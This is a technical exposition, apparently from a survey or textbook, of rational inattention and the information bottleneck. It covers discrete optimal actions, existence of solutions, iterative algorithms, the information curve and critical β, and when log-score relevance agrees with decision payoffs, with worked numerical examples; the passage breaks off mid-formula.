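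*Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment* (Woodford, 2008) models firms that keep a price unchanged until they pay a fixed cost to review it. Between reviews, they have only limited information about whether a review is due. The best signal again has one value per action, "review" or "leave it". With perfect information, a firm would review its price as soon as the price had drifted a certain distance from the best one. Woodford's firms instead become gradually more likely to review as the gap widens, so the timing is partly random.

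### When normal signals stop being best

The simple results so far require a squared loss and a normal prior. Sims complained in 2006 that economists were assuming normally distributed uncertainty in models where people would not choose it. He also saw a problem with using squared loss as an approximation. The approximation works well when errors are small, but people's errors must be large if inattention is to explain much of the slowness in the economy.

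Sims's own example is a person who divides their wealth w between spending now and spending later, but knows only roughly how much they have. If they spend c now, their payoff is log c + log(w − c), so with full knowledge of w they would spend half of it now. A normally distributed error would be disastrous because it would sometimes lead them to spend more than they own. The best signal has to rule this out completely, and he shows that a finite amount of information is enough.

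Sims solved the problem on a computer for wealth between 0 and 1, with larger amounts more likely. At an information price of 0.5, the person spends exactly 0.4 with probability 0.72 and never chooses several other amounts, although wealth varies continuously. He found the same clumping with every prior he tried, but he used a coarse grid of 16 possible spending levels, which may have caused the clumping.

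### A few actions for a continuum of states

Matějka and Sims studied losses that depend only on the distance between the action and the state. They proved that if the loss is smooth enough, as squared error is, and the state lies within a bounded range, the best strategy uses only finitely many actions.

The proof uses the static problem's condition that the average of exp(u(a,x)/λ)/Z(x) over the prior must equal 1 for every action in use. This average is an analytic function of the action, so its values at infinitely many points clustered around one spot determine it everywhere. If people used infinitely many actions in a bounded range, the actions would have to cluster somewhere, and the average would equal 1 for every conceivable action. But an action far from all possible states has a very low payoff in every state, so its average is close to 0. The number of actions in use must therefore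 be finite.

Matějka and Sims give a test for smooth priors when the state has no bounds. A smooth spread of actions is optimal if the state can be written as the action plus an independent error whose density is proportional to exp(u/λ). Otherwise the actions are separate points. With squared loss, the error is normal with variance λ/2, so a normal prior with variance s² passes the test when s² is above λ/2. Below that, people choose a single action, as before.

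The result for a normal prior is sensitive to small changes in that prior. Matějka and Sims cut off the prior at three standard deviations, which removes about 0.3% of the probability. The best strategy then uses only three actions with roughly half a bit of information, and five with 0.56 bits. They also note that visibly different strategies can earn nearly identical payoffs. The exact number of actions is therefore a weak prediction about real people, who would lose almost nothing by using a few more.

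The prediction is more robust for states with fat tails, where extreme values are rare but very large. For the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, squared loss never gives a smooth spread of actions, however easy or hard it is to acquire information. People mostly stay at one central action and save their attention for the extremes. Their behaviour can remain unchanged for a long time, then jump and return to exactly its old level. Grocery prices often do this, and a fixed cost of changing prices does not explain why a shop would go back to the old price. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, extend the result and also connect discrete actions to behaviour that persists when the decision is repeated.

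### Does a solution exist?

Hashimzade (2018), in *On the solution of the variational optimisation in the rational inattention framework*, argues that Sims's problem usually has no solution. Her argument comes from the calculus of variations, which deals with choosing a whole function. In a typical problem of that kind, the condition for an optimum is a differential equation, and it has free constants that one can adjust to meet further requirements. Sims's objective contains no derivatives of the unknown function, so there are no constants to adjust. The condition she derives is

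p(a|x) = p(a) exp(u(a,x)/λ),

and in general these probabilities don't add up to 1 in each state. She concludes that neither Sims's squared-loss problem nor his saving problem has a solution.

Hashimzade's formula is the logit formula without Z(x), because she leaves out the constraints that the probabilities add up to 1 in every state. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and these multipliers become Z(x). Sims included the constraints, but Hashimzade rejects his derivation because he wrote the constraint for a single level of wealth without summing over all levels. She is right about the notation, but restoring the missing sum leads to the same condition he used.

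The investors' original yes-or-no problem is a good test of Hashimzade's probabilities. At λ = 0.675, exp(u/λ) is 4.40 for approving a good project and 1 for rejecting it. The probabilities for a good project therefore add up to 4.40p + (1 − p), where p is the approval rate, and this is more than 1 unless the investors never approve anything. But the problem does have an optimum, because its only unknowns are the approval probabilities for good and bad projects. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a continuous function on such a set always has a maximum. For squared loss and a normal prior, the entropy argument gives the optimum without calculus of variations.

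A stronger version of the objection is that, even with Z(x) in place, there may be no solution that gives every action a positive probability. This happens with the Cauchy prior, and with a normal prior whose variance is below λ/2. A discrete optimum still exists in these cases, but it leaves most actions unused, and unused actions need only satisfy an inequality. Engh's existence result covers many other problems in which the set of actions is bounded. Hashimzade's paper therefore gives good reason not to assume a smooth solution, but it does not show that no solution exists.

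### Past choices as the prior

Most repeated decisions are neither squared-loss problems nor fresh starts. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka solved the general case in 2017, and Maćkowiak and colleagues summarise the result. Choices still follow the logit formula, but the overall frequency p(a) becomes the frequency of the action given everything the person has done before. (The payoff in the formula also has to include the effect on later decisions.)

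People never acquire information before it affects their actions, so two people with the same history of actions hold the same beliefs. Someone who knows that history can therefore work out the prior for the next decision.

Suppose the investors review the same project every year, and its quality switches between good and bad with probability 10% from one year to the next. For simplicity, let them consider only the current year's payoff, with λ = 0.675. After an approval they are almost certain that the project is good, so they start the next year believing it is good with probability 0.90. After a rejection they start at 0.28. If the project is good in the second year, they approve it 97% of the time after an approval and only 25% of the time after a rejection. An observer who saw only the decisions might conclude that the investors faced a cost of changing course, or were stubborn.

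## The information bottleneck: compressing one variable to keep what it says about another

Rate-distortion theory needs a distortion function to rank summaries. Tishby and colleagues objected that nobody can supply one for speech or text. The features of a sound wave that matter depend on the listener's auditory system and the sounds they heard as a child, so no one knows how bad it is to replace one wave with another. Choosing a distortion function arbitrarily means choosing the features arbitrarily. The researchers saw the same difficulty in working out which features of a protein's sequence determine its structure.

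In many of these cases, though, people have data on a second variable, such as a transcript of the speech or the protein's three-dimensional shape. The information bottleneck uses this relevance variable, y, in place of a distortion function, and minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β is the weight on relevant information. Somebody still has to decide what matters. If y is the transcript, the best summary of a recording keeps the words, and if y is the speaker's identity, it keeps the voice. But naming a second variable is usually easier than pricing every possible confusion, and data can supply the rest. (Tishby and colleagues take the joint distribution p(x,y) as known and leave its estimation aside.)

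In the project example, suppose nobody can observe a project's quality y directly. An analyst reads a dossier x that is wrong about quality one time in ten, so it carries 1 − h(0.1), or 0.531, bits of information about quality. The analyst may pass on at most half a bit per dossier. The analyst sees only the dossier, so the summary t depends on quality only through it. By the data-processing inequality, I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(X;T).

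### Where the distortion comes from

The solution follows from the same kind of argument as the logit formula. Suppose that on seeing dossier x the analyst shifts a little probability towards the summary t. Per unit of p(x), I(X;T) changes at the rate log [p(t|x)/p(t)], as before. The shift also makes t more common for each quality y, in proportion to how often that quality goes with x, so I(T;Y) changes at the rate

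Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|t)/p(y)].

At the best table, for each x, the quantity

log [p(t|x)/p(t)] − β Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|t)/p(y)]

again has the same value for every summary in use. Now add β Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p(y)]. This depends only on x, so the total is still the same for every t, and the two sums combine into β times a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Rearranging gives

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x).

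This is Shannon's rate-distortion solution, with the divergence as the distortion and β as the steepness. Tishby and colleagues emphasise that they derived this distortion from the two mutual informations rather than assuming it. The divergence measures how much the prediction of y changes when it is made from the summary instead of the dossier, so dossiers that lead to similar predictions tend to get the same summary, however different they look. The average divergence is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the relevant information that summarising loses.

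An ordinary distortion function is fixed in advance. This one depends on the solution, because the prediction p(y|t) depends on which dossiers the analyst summarises as t. Two more equations are needed:

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x) and p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t).

Tishby and colleagues call the three together the self-consistent equations.

### Solving the equations by iteration

The equations suggest an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Start with any table p(t|x) and repeat three steps:

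1. Compute the frequency p(t) of each summary.
2. Compute the prediction p(y|t) that each summary supports.
3. Compute a new table from the exponential formula.

Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, give a clean account of why this works. They replace p(t) and p(y|t) in the objective with guesses. The result equals the true objective when both guesses are right and is larger otherwise. Each step then finds the best value of one of the three distributions while holding the other two fixed, so the objective never rises. (Their version also allows measures of relevance other than mutual information.)

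For the dossier at β = 1.786, a run can start with a summary that copies the dossier exactly. After one round, the summary differs from the dossier 4.2% of the time. Further rounds raise this rate to 6.4%, 7.9%, 8.8% and 9.4%, and it settles at 11%.

The iteration can also converge to a solution that isn't the best one, because this problem, unlike rational inattention, isn't convex. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are convex in the table, but the objective subtracts one from the other, so it can have several local minima. This happens because the predictions p(y|t) are chosen together with the table. If the predictions were fixed, this would be an ordinary rate-distortion problem, which is convex.

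For example, suppose each dossier has one part about the project's quality, which is wrong 10% of the time, and another about its size, which is wrong 20% of the time. Quality and size are independent, each has two equally likely values, and the relevance variable is the pair. The analyst may write only "yes" or "no". The best summary copies the part about quality and keeps 0.53 bits about the pair. Copying the part about size keeps only 0.28 bits. But at β = 10, a run that starts close to this second summary ends there, because every small change makes the objective worse.

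The algorithm can also get stuck at a summary that ignores the dossier. All values of such a summary lead to the same prediction, so the divergence is the same for each value and the formula returns the table unchanged. This happens at every β, even when a better summary exists. Tishby and colleagues suggest starting from a small β and raising it gradually. Trying several starting tables also helps, but neither method guarantees the global optimum.

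### The information curve

The information curve plots the highest achievable I(T;Y) against the budget for I(X;T). Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, collect its main properties. The curve starts at zero, never falls, and reaches I(X;Y) at the latest when the budget equals H(X). It is also concave, because choosing between two summaries by a coin toss and recording the toss averages both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) across the two.

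Minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is equivalent to sliding a line with slope 1/β upwards until it last touches the curve. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the solution is therefore 1/β, the amount of relevant information that the last bit of budget bought. (Many later papers put the multiplier on I(X;T) instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.)

For two equally likely states and symmetric errors, a symmetric summary is best, as Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) explain in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*. If the summary differs from the dossier with probability ε, it differs from the true quality with probability 0.1 + 0.8ε. It carries 1 − h(ε) bits about the dossier and 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8ε) bits about quality. Half a bit allows ε = 0.11, which makes the summary wrong about quality 18.8% of the time and keeps 0.303 bits. The ratio of the two rates of change gives the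 slope:

0.8 × log(0.812/0.188) / log(0.89/0.11) = 0.56, so β = 1.79.

The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Bits about the dossier | Summary differs from dossier | Bits about quality | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | up to 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 21% | 0.156 | 1.64 |
| 0.50 | 11% | 0.303 | 1.79 |
| 0.75 | 4% | 0.433 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.531 | infinite |

Passing on every second dossier in full would also use half a bit per project, but it would keep only 0.266 bits about quality. The noisy summary of every dossier keeps more because the first bits about a dossier carry more information about quality than the last ones. The summary is still for general use, however, and a reading of "good" leaves the investors only 81% sure that the project is good, below the 7/8 (87.5%) they need to approve it.

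Asoodeh and Calmon describe a statistical task, studied by Ahlswede and Csiszár, in which the height of the curve determines how quickly false positives become rarer as data accumulate. A statistician has the true qualities of many projects and compressed versions of their dossiers, and must decide whether the dossiers are related to quality. The statistician accepts a fixed risk of missing a real connection. If the dossiers are compressed to half a bit each, then in long runs each further project multiplies the chance of reporting a connection where none exists by about 2^(−0.303), or 0.81. With the full dossiers, the factor is 0.69.

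### The critical β

The top row of the table covers every β up to 1.5625. At these values the best summary carries no information about the dossier, even though the dossier is informative about quality. When ε = ½ − e for a small e, the summary carries about 2e² nats about the dossier and about 2(0.8e)² nats about quality, or 0.64 times as much. This ratio is the slope of the curve at the origin. Since the curve is concave, each bit about the dossier adds at most 0.64 bits about quality. If β is below 1/0.64, that gain, multiplied by β, is less than the one bit about the dossier needed to get it.

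The curve's slope at the origin is at most 1, because I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T). Tishby and colleagues described this slope as infinite, which can't be literally right. The critical β is never below 1, and noise raises it.

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies this threshold for general data. The threshold's reciprocal is the largest ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) that any summary can achieve. This largest ratio is at least the square of the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of x and any function of y. For the dossier, the maximal correlation is 0.8 and its square, 0.64, equals the slope at the origin, so the bound is exact in that case.

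They also derive a condition that is easier to compute. Take any group Ω of states. A β above

(1/p(Ω) − 1) / (Σ_y p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1)

is enough for some informative summary to beat an empty one. For the dossiers that read "good", this is (2 − 1)/(1.64 − 1), or 1.5625 again. The expression is small for a large group whose members allow a confident prediction of some otherwise uncommon value of y. Such a group tends to be what the summary picks up first as β rises.

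The threshold matters because people usually choose β by trial and error. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. The networks learned nothing when β was below about 3.25. The formula gives a threshold of 2.8 for equally common digits. In their tests, smaller networks, which predict the labels less well, needed a larger β. With very noisy labels the threshold can be around 500, so an analyst who tries only moderate values may wrongly conclude that x and y are unrelated.

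### An earlier solution by concave envelope

Witsenhausen and Wyner studied this problem before it was called the information bottleneck. In *A conditional entropy bound for a pair of discrete random variables* (1975), they asked how small the remaining uncertainty about Y can be once T is known, for a given remaining uncertainty about X, when T depends on Y only through X. The entropies of X and Y are fixed, so the answer is the information curve in different coordinates. They wanted the result for proofs in information theory, and the 1999 paper does not cite them.

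Their method works with posteriors. Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems*, set it out step by step for a wider class of information measures. In the project example, let q be the belief, after the summary, that the dossier reads "good". The project is then good with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is equivalent to maximising the average of

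h(q)/β − h(0.1 + 0.8q)

over all ways of splitting the prior. The first term rewards leaving the dossier uncertain, and the second penalises leaving the quality uncertain. As with any choice of signal, the best average is the height of the concave envelope at the prior.

Below the critical β, the graph has a single hump at q = 1/2, and sending nothing is best. Above the critical β, the graph dips at 1/2 and has a hump on either side. At β = 1.786 the humps are at 0.11 and 0.89, and the string pulled over the graph is straight between them. Those two values of q are the posteriors of the summary with 11% error.

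Because the envelope is computed from the whole graph at once, it gives the global optimum and cannot get stuck at a local one. But the graph needs one fewer dimension than x has values, so the method is practical only when x has few values. For binary x and y with symmetric noise, the method gives a closed formula, which Wyner and Ziv found in the 1970s and information theorists call Mrs. Gerber's Lemma.

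If the prior changes so that 60% of dossiers read "good", and the dossiers are as reliable as before, the string still touches the graph at 0.11 and 0.89. Only the weights change, so the analyst reports "good" 63% of the time instead of 50%. Caplin and Dean's result for rational inattention has the same form. Hsu and colleagues point out that this helps in practice, because a small error in estimating p(x) leaves the best posteriors unchanged.

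The number of summaries needed is also limited. Asoodeh and Calmon prove that T never needs more values than X has, whereas the general bound people had relied on allowed one more.

### Normally distributed variables

When x and y are single, jointly normal numbers with correlation ρ, the best summary is x plus independent normal noise. A budget of R nats leaves a fraction e^(−2R) of the variance of x unresolved, as in the pricing problem. The variance of y that remains after the summary has two parts. The fraction 1 − ρ² was never in x, and the fraction ρ²e^(−2R) was in x but not in the summary. The curve is therefore

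I(T;Y) = ½ log [1 / (1 − ρ² + ρ²e^(−2R))].

At ρ = 0.8, a half-bit summary of x leaves 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68 of the variance of y unexplained, so it keeps 0.28 bits of the 0.74 bits that x contains about y. The slope of the information curve at the origin is ρ², so the critical β is 1/ρ² = 1.5625, the same as for the dossier.

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2003) solved the case in which x and y are lists of jointly normal measurements. The optimal summary is a noisy linear projection, which consists of one or more weighted sums of the measurements, with noise added to each. These sums are closely related to those in canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly.

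As Zaidi and colleagues describe, the summary gains combinations of the x's as β increases. Each combination enters when β reaches 1/ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the best matching combination of the y's. If the two strongest correlations are 0.8 and 0.5, the summary is empty until the first combination enters at β = 1.56. The second enters at β = 4, when the first is already using 1.2 bits.

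This resembles reverse water-filling, except that the quantities that vary most no longer get bits first. A large fluctuation unrelated to y gets no bits. The variance of a measurement makes no difference, since converting it from metres to millimetres changes the variance but leaves every mutual information unchanged.

### When y is a function of x

The dossier is sometimes wrong about quality. Suppose instead that the analyst has a file that always states the quality correctly, along with a great deal of other material. Then y is a deterministic function of x, as it is in most labelled datasets, where each input appears with only one label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the method behaves quite differently in this case.

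I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y), and in the deterministic case the curve reaches whichever limit is lower. Suppose the analyst copies the quality from the file with probability α and otherwise hands over a blank page. This summary depends on the file only through the quality, so I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are equal. Both rise from 0 to H(Y) as α goes from 0 to 1. The curve is therefore a straight line with slope 1 up to the corner at H(Y), which is one bit for the projects, and flat after that.

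A sliding line cannot single out a point between the ends of a straight segment. For any finite β above 1, the line last touches the curve at the corner, so the best summary specifies the quality in full. For any β below 1, it last touches at the origin. At β = 1, all points on the segment tie. An analyst limited to half a bit could therefore try every value of β without finding one that singles out a half-bit summary.

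Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this when they trained a network on handwritten digits. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution on the curve: no compression, the corner and an empty summary. The jump from the corner to the empty summary came at a β of about 2.2 in the notation used here, but in theory it should come at 1. They attribute the gap to the approximations in their training procedure.

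They instead square the information term and maximise I(T;Y) − c I(X;T)². Curves of equal value now bend, so each c selects exactly one value of I(X;T). On the straight segment that value is 1/(2c), so c = 1 gives half a bit in the projects example. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, restates the general rule that capping I(X;T) is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of it from I(T;Y) only if the curve is strictly concave. The curve is strictly concave if every value of y is possible for every x, as with the fallible dossier.

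An almost deterministic relation causes nearly the same problem. If the dossier were wrong one time in a thousand, every summary from an empty one to one with 0.98 bits would correspond to a β between 1.004 and 1.1. An analyst who tried β = 1, 2 and 3 would get an empty summary, then two nearly complete ones.

Squaring the compression term does not solve the second problem, which is that the copy-or-blank summary is optimal at every point on the segment. Kolchinsky and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Under a tighter limit on information, a summary that gives the exact class some of the time and nothing otherwise scores just as well as the kind one might hope for, which merges border collies with golden retrievers and keeps both apart from teapots.

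This is because when y is certain given x, the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) reduces to −log p(y|t) for the correct class. It depends only on the probability assigned to that class, so if the correct class is a dog breed, it doesn't matter whether the remaining probability goes to a similar breed or to a teapot. The bottleneck treats two inputs as similar only if their distributions p(y|x) overlap, and with deterministic labels, inputs from different classes have no overlap.

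In the digit experiments, the squared version did merge classes as the compression penalty rose, from ten clusters to six and then three. At one setting, the network put 1 and 7 each in its own cluster and the other eight digits together, but other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so any division into groups of eight, one and one keeps about the same amount of information. A meaningful grouping requires a further criterion, or a relevance variable that records how closely the digits resemble each other.

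## When relevance and usefulness agree, and when they do not

The information bottleneck has a relevance variable but no payoff, while rational inattention requires a payoff. With one particular payoff, the two models have the same equations. With most others, they yield different signals, and the bottleneck's signal can be useless to the person who receives it.

### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a client sees only the analyst's summary t of a dossier x and has to forecast the project's quality y. The client reports a probability r(y) for each quality. Once the true quality is known, the client receives the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave that quality. In bits, a forecast of 80% "good" earns −0.32 if the project is good and −2.32 if it is bad.

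After seeing t, the client expects to earn

Σ_y p(y|t) log r(y) = −H(Y|T = t) − D(p(y|t)‖r).

The divergence is zero only when r equals p(y|t), so the client does best by reporting their actual beliefs. Their average score over the signals is then −H(Y|T), the negative of the entropy that remains after the signal. Without a signal, they would report the prior and score −H(Y) on average. The signal therefore raises the best expected score by H(Y) − H(Y|T), which equals I(T;Y).

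For example, a client with no summary forecasts 50% and scores −1 bit. With the analyst's half-bit summary, the client forecasts either 81.2% or 18.8% and scores 0.812 log₂ 0.812 + 0.188 log₂ 0.188 = −0.697 bits on average. The summary therefore raises the average score by 0.303 bits, which equals the amount of relevant information it contains.

Now charge the client λ for each unit of I(X;T). They maximise

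I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T) − H(Y).

H(Y) is the same for every signal, so it can be dropped. Dividing the remaining terms by −λ turns the problem into minimising I(X;T) − (1/λ) I(T;Y), which is the information bottleneck with β = 1/λ.

The solutions also have the same form. On dossier x, the forecast p(y|t) has an expected score of −H(Y|X = x) − D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). The entropy is the same for every forecast, so the normalizing factor Z(x) absorbs it, and the logit formula becomes the exponential formula of Tishby and colleagues. Their distortion is therefore the expected score the client loses by forecasting from the summary instead of the dossier.

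*On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) describes λ as a conversion factor between payoffs and bits. Here the payoff is already in bits, so λ is a plain number. When λ is 1 or more, the client acquires no information, which restates the earlier result that the critical β is never below 1.

A few real payoffs have this form. Suppose a gambler can bet on each project's quality, a winning bet returns double the stake, and the gambler always divides all their money between the two outcomes. Each bet multiplies their wealth by 2r(y), so its long-run growth depends on the average of log r(y). With the half-bit summary, their wealth grows by a factor of 2^0.303 per bet, or about 23%. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) mention in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* that Erkip and Cover made the same point about investment portfolios, where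 mutual information is the extra growth rate a signal makes possible.

### Why one problem looks convex and the other does not

If rational inattention and the information bottleneck are the same problem, we need to explain why rational inattention is convex while a search for the best bottleneck summary can get stuck at a poor one.

In rational inattention, each action has a fixed payoff in each state. When the actions are forecasts, the table lists every possible forecast and gives the probability of choosing each one for each dossier. The expected score is linear in this very long table and mutual information is convex in it, so every local optimum is global. The bottleneck uses a short table with a few labels, and the forecast for each label changes whenever the table does.

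At β = 1.786, the half-bit summary and a copy with the words "good" and "bad" swapped both have an objective of 0.5 − 1.786 × 0.303 = −0.04. Averaging their short tables entry by entry gives every dossier each word with probability 1/2. The resulting summary carries no information and has an objective of 0, which is worse than both. The objective is therefore not convex in the entries of the short table. In the long table the two summaries are identical, since both lead to a forecast of 81.2% half the time and 18.8% the other half, so averaging them changes nothing.

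The concave-envelope method uses the same idea. Jiao and colleagues show that a signal's value, for any payoff, is the average over posteriors of some convex function, minus that function's value at the prior. The information I(X;T) can be written in this way as well. The objective is then a weighted sum with one weight for every possible posterior, and the weights only have to average the posteriors to the prior. Such a problem is a linear programme. (Caplin and Dean's warning about false optima concerns someone who moves a few posteriors around while also changing their weights, which is not linear.)

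In the earlier example of a dossier about quality and size, a search at β = 10 got stuck at the summary that copies the part about size. That summary's objective is −1.78, compared with −4.31 for copying the part about quality. Someone who chooses weights can immediately improve the objective by 0.025 by moving 1% of the weight from the first summary's posteriors to the second's. But the mixture needs four labels, and the analyst had only two. The linear version also becomes unmanageable when x has many values, because there are too many possible posteriors to list.

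### Why the log score?

Changing the payoff would change the bottleneck. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) measures uncertainty under each loss function as the smallest expected loss achievable with a given belief. The log score gives Shannon entropy, and a squared-error score for a forecast q gives q(1 − q). In each case, a signal's value is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty.

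Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, argue that three requirements on a score leave only the logarithm:

- **Locality:** the score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.
- **Strict propriety:** reporting one's true beliefs is the only way to maximise the expected score.
- **Aggregation coherence:** forecasting the continent and then the country within it earns the same total as forecasting the country directly.

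Locality means that the score is a function s of only the probability assigned to the true outcome. If the forecaster assigns probability r to a continent and probability t to a country within that continent, the country's overall probability is rt, and coherence requires s(rt) = s(r) + s(t), up to a constant. If s is continuous, only logarithms satisfy this equation. Strict propriety then means that the score rises with the probability assigned to the true outcome.

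Their example has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one occurs. The log score passes the test because log 0.3 = log 0.5 + log 0.6, where 0.5 is the probability of the group formed by the last two outcomes and 0.6 is the second outcome's share of that group. The squared-error score fails because the direct and two-stage forecasts receive different penalties. Summed over the outcomes, the direct forecast's penalty is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. The two-stage forecast's penalty is 0.50 for the group plus 0.32 for the outcome within it, or 0.82.

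One step in their written proof does not hold. They consider two outcomes and conclude that locality and propriety already force the score to be logarithmic, but the squared-error score also satisfies the condition they derive there. The theorem is still true, because coherence across three or more outcomes is enough by itself to force the logarithm. With only two outcomes, there is nothing to aggregate, and every score is local because one probability determines the other. The argument therefore doesn't single out the log score for projects classed only as good or bad, unless the same score must also be used for finer outcomes.

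Jiao and colleagues derive the same dividing line from a different requirement. They require that recoding the outcomes never raises the signal's value if the recoding preserves everything the signal is informative about. With three or more outcomes, the value must then be a multiple of mutual information. With two, it can be the average fall in any concave measure of uncertainty that treats the outcomes symmetrically.

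Swapping the names of two outcomes is a recoding of this kind, so under this requirement a signal's value cannot depend on which outcome is which. The signal's value to the investors does depend on this, because they gain 1 on a good project and lose 7 on a bad one. The requirement is reasonable for a general measure of relevance, but not for a particular decision with unequal stakes.

Polson and Zantedeschi say that their result depends on the axioms and does not invalidate other objectives. They also use mutual information as a penalty on complicated forecasting rules. The axioms support mutual information as a measure of what a signal adds to a forecast, but treating it as the cost of producing the signal requires a further assumption.

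### Half a bit that is worth nothing

The investors must approve or reject each project, and even the full dossier is worth little to them. A "good" dossier raises their belief in the project to 0.9, where approval is worth 8 × 0.9 − 7 = 0.2. After a "bad" one, approval would lose them 6.2. They approve the half of projects with good dossiers and earn 0.1 on average across all projects.

The bottleneck's half-bit summary never raises their belief above 0.812. They need a belief of at least 7/8 to accept a project, so they reject every one, as they would have without the summary.

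To find the best half-bit signal for the investors, solve the rational inattention problem with payoffs of 0.2 and −6.2 for approval. Let r₁ be the belief that the dossier reads "good" when they approve, and r₀ the belief when they reject. The optimality conditions are

r₁ = r₀ exp(0.2/λ) and 1 − r₁ = (1 − r₀) exp(−6.2/λ).

At λ = 0.135, the second exponential is about 10⁻²⁰, so r₁ is practically 1 and r₀ is exp(−0.2/0.135), or 0.227. Because the beliefs must average to 1/2, the approval rate is (0.5 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227) = 0.353. The signal carries 1 − 0.647 × h(0.227) = 0.50 bits about the dossier, which meets the budget and is half of the dossier's information. With it, the investors earn an average of 0.353 × 0.2 = 0.071 per project, or 71% of the full dossier's value.

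This signal carries less information about quality than the bottleneck's summary. An approved project is good with probability 0.9, and a rejected one with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.227 = 0.282. The relevant information is 1 − 0.353 × h(0.9) − 0.647 × h(0.282), or 0.28 bits, compared with 0.30. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Bits about the dossier | Bottleneck: bits about quality | Bottleneck: payoff | Best for investors: bits about quality | Best for investors: payoff |
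|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.100 | 0.53 | 0.100 |

The bottleneck's summary has no value unless it differs from the dossier less than 3.1% of the time, which takes 0.80 bits. Its errors fall equally on good and bad dossiers, because the log score treats the two alike. The investors' signal makes nearly all its errors on good dossiers, where a mistake loses the investors only 0.2.

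If a bad project returned −1 instead of −7, approval would be worth 0.8 after a good dossier and −0.8 after a bad one. The bottleneck's summary would then be the best signal for the investors at every budget, and they would earn 0.31 per project with half a bit. The log score is therefore sufficient for the two models to agree, but not necessary.

### Information about the best action

In the dossier example, the two signals carry nearly the same number of relevant bits. The gap can be much wider, as in the earlier example from Rauh and colleagues in which the signal with more bits earns less. The state is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Action A pays 1 in state 1, action B pays 1 in state 2, and nothing else pays. Each signal has two equally likely readings, which lead to these posteriors:

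| Signal and reading | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Entropy in bits | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal, low | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.811 | 1/4 |
| First signal, high | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second signal, low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second signal, high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

The prior entropy is 1.561 bits. The first signal leaves an average of 0.906 and so carries 0.656 bits, while the second leaves 1.25 and carries 0.311. (The paper gives 0.415 bits for the entropy in the first row, but a belief split 3 to 1 has 0.811. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion.)

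A decision maker with no signal could take action A every time and earn 3/8 on average, the same as with the first signal. The first signal therefore adds nothing to the payoff, even though it carries more than twice as many bits as the second signal, which raises the average payoff to 1/2.

An analyst might try to prevent this by making the best action the relevance variable. In this example, that variable records only whether the state is 2, since B is best in state 2 and A is at least as good as B in the other states. Both signals carry 0.311 bits about this variable, so they tie on relevant information. The second signal ranks higher under the bottleneck objective only because it carries fewer bits about the state. It is better for the decision maker because it detects state 1 more reliably, and A is better than B in that state. The relevance variable groups state 0 with state 1, even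 though A and B are equally good in state 0. Mutual information with the best action does not measure how much worse the other action would be.

### Choosing a model

Someone who knows the payoff should use it, because rational inattention then gives the best signal for that decision. Maximising relevant bits can do no better.

The case for the bottleneck is stronger when many people will use the same summary for purposes that nobody can list in advance. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose users judge the forecasts in different ways. For two-valued outcomes and any smooth, convex and strictly proper score (with some technical conditions), the loss from forecasting q when the true probability is p is at most a constant times D(p‖q), which is the loss under the log score.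 A forecaster who keeps the log-score loss small therefore keeps the losses under these other scores small.

For squared error, the bound is (p − q)² ≤ D(p‖q), with the divergence in nats. The half-bit summary leaves out 0.228 bits (0.158 nats) of the dossier's information about quality, so anyone with a squared-error payoff loses at most 0.158 by using the summary instead of the dossier, and the actual loss is 0.063.

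The investors' payoff has a sharp corner at 7/8, so this result does not cover them. A weaker bound does. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extend a result of Györfi and colleagues on decisions made from a degraded signal. In its mutual-information form, the expected loss is at most

√(2σ²L),

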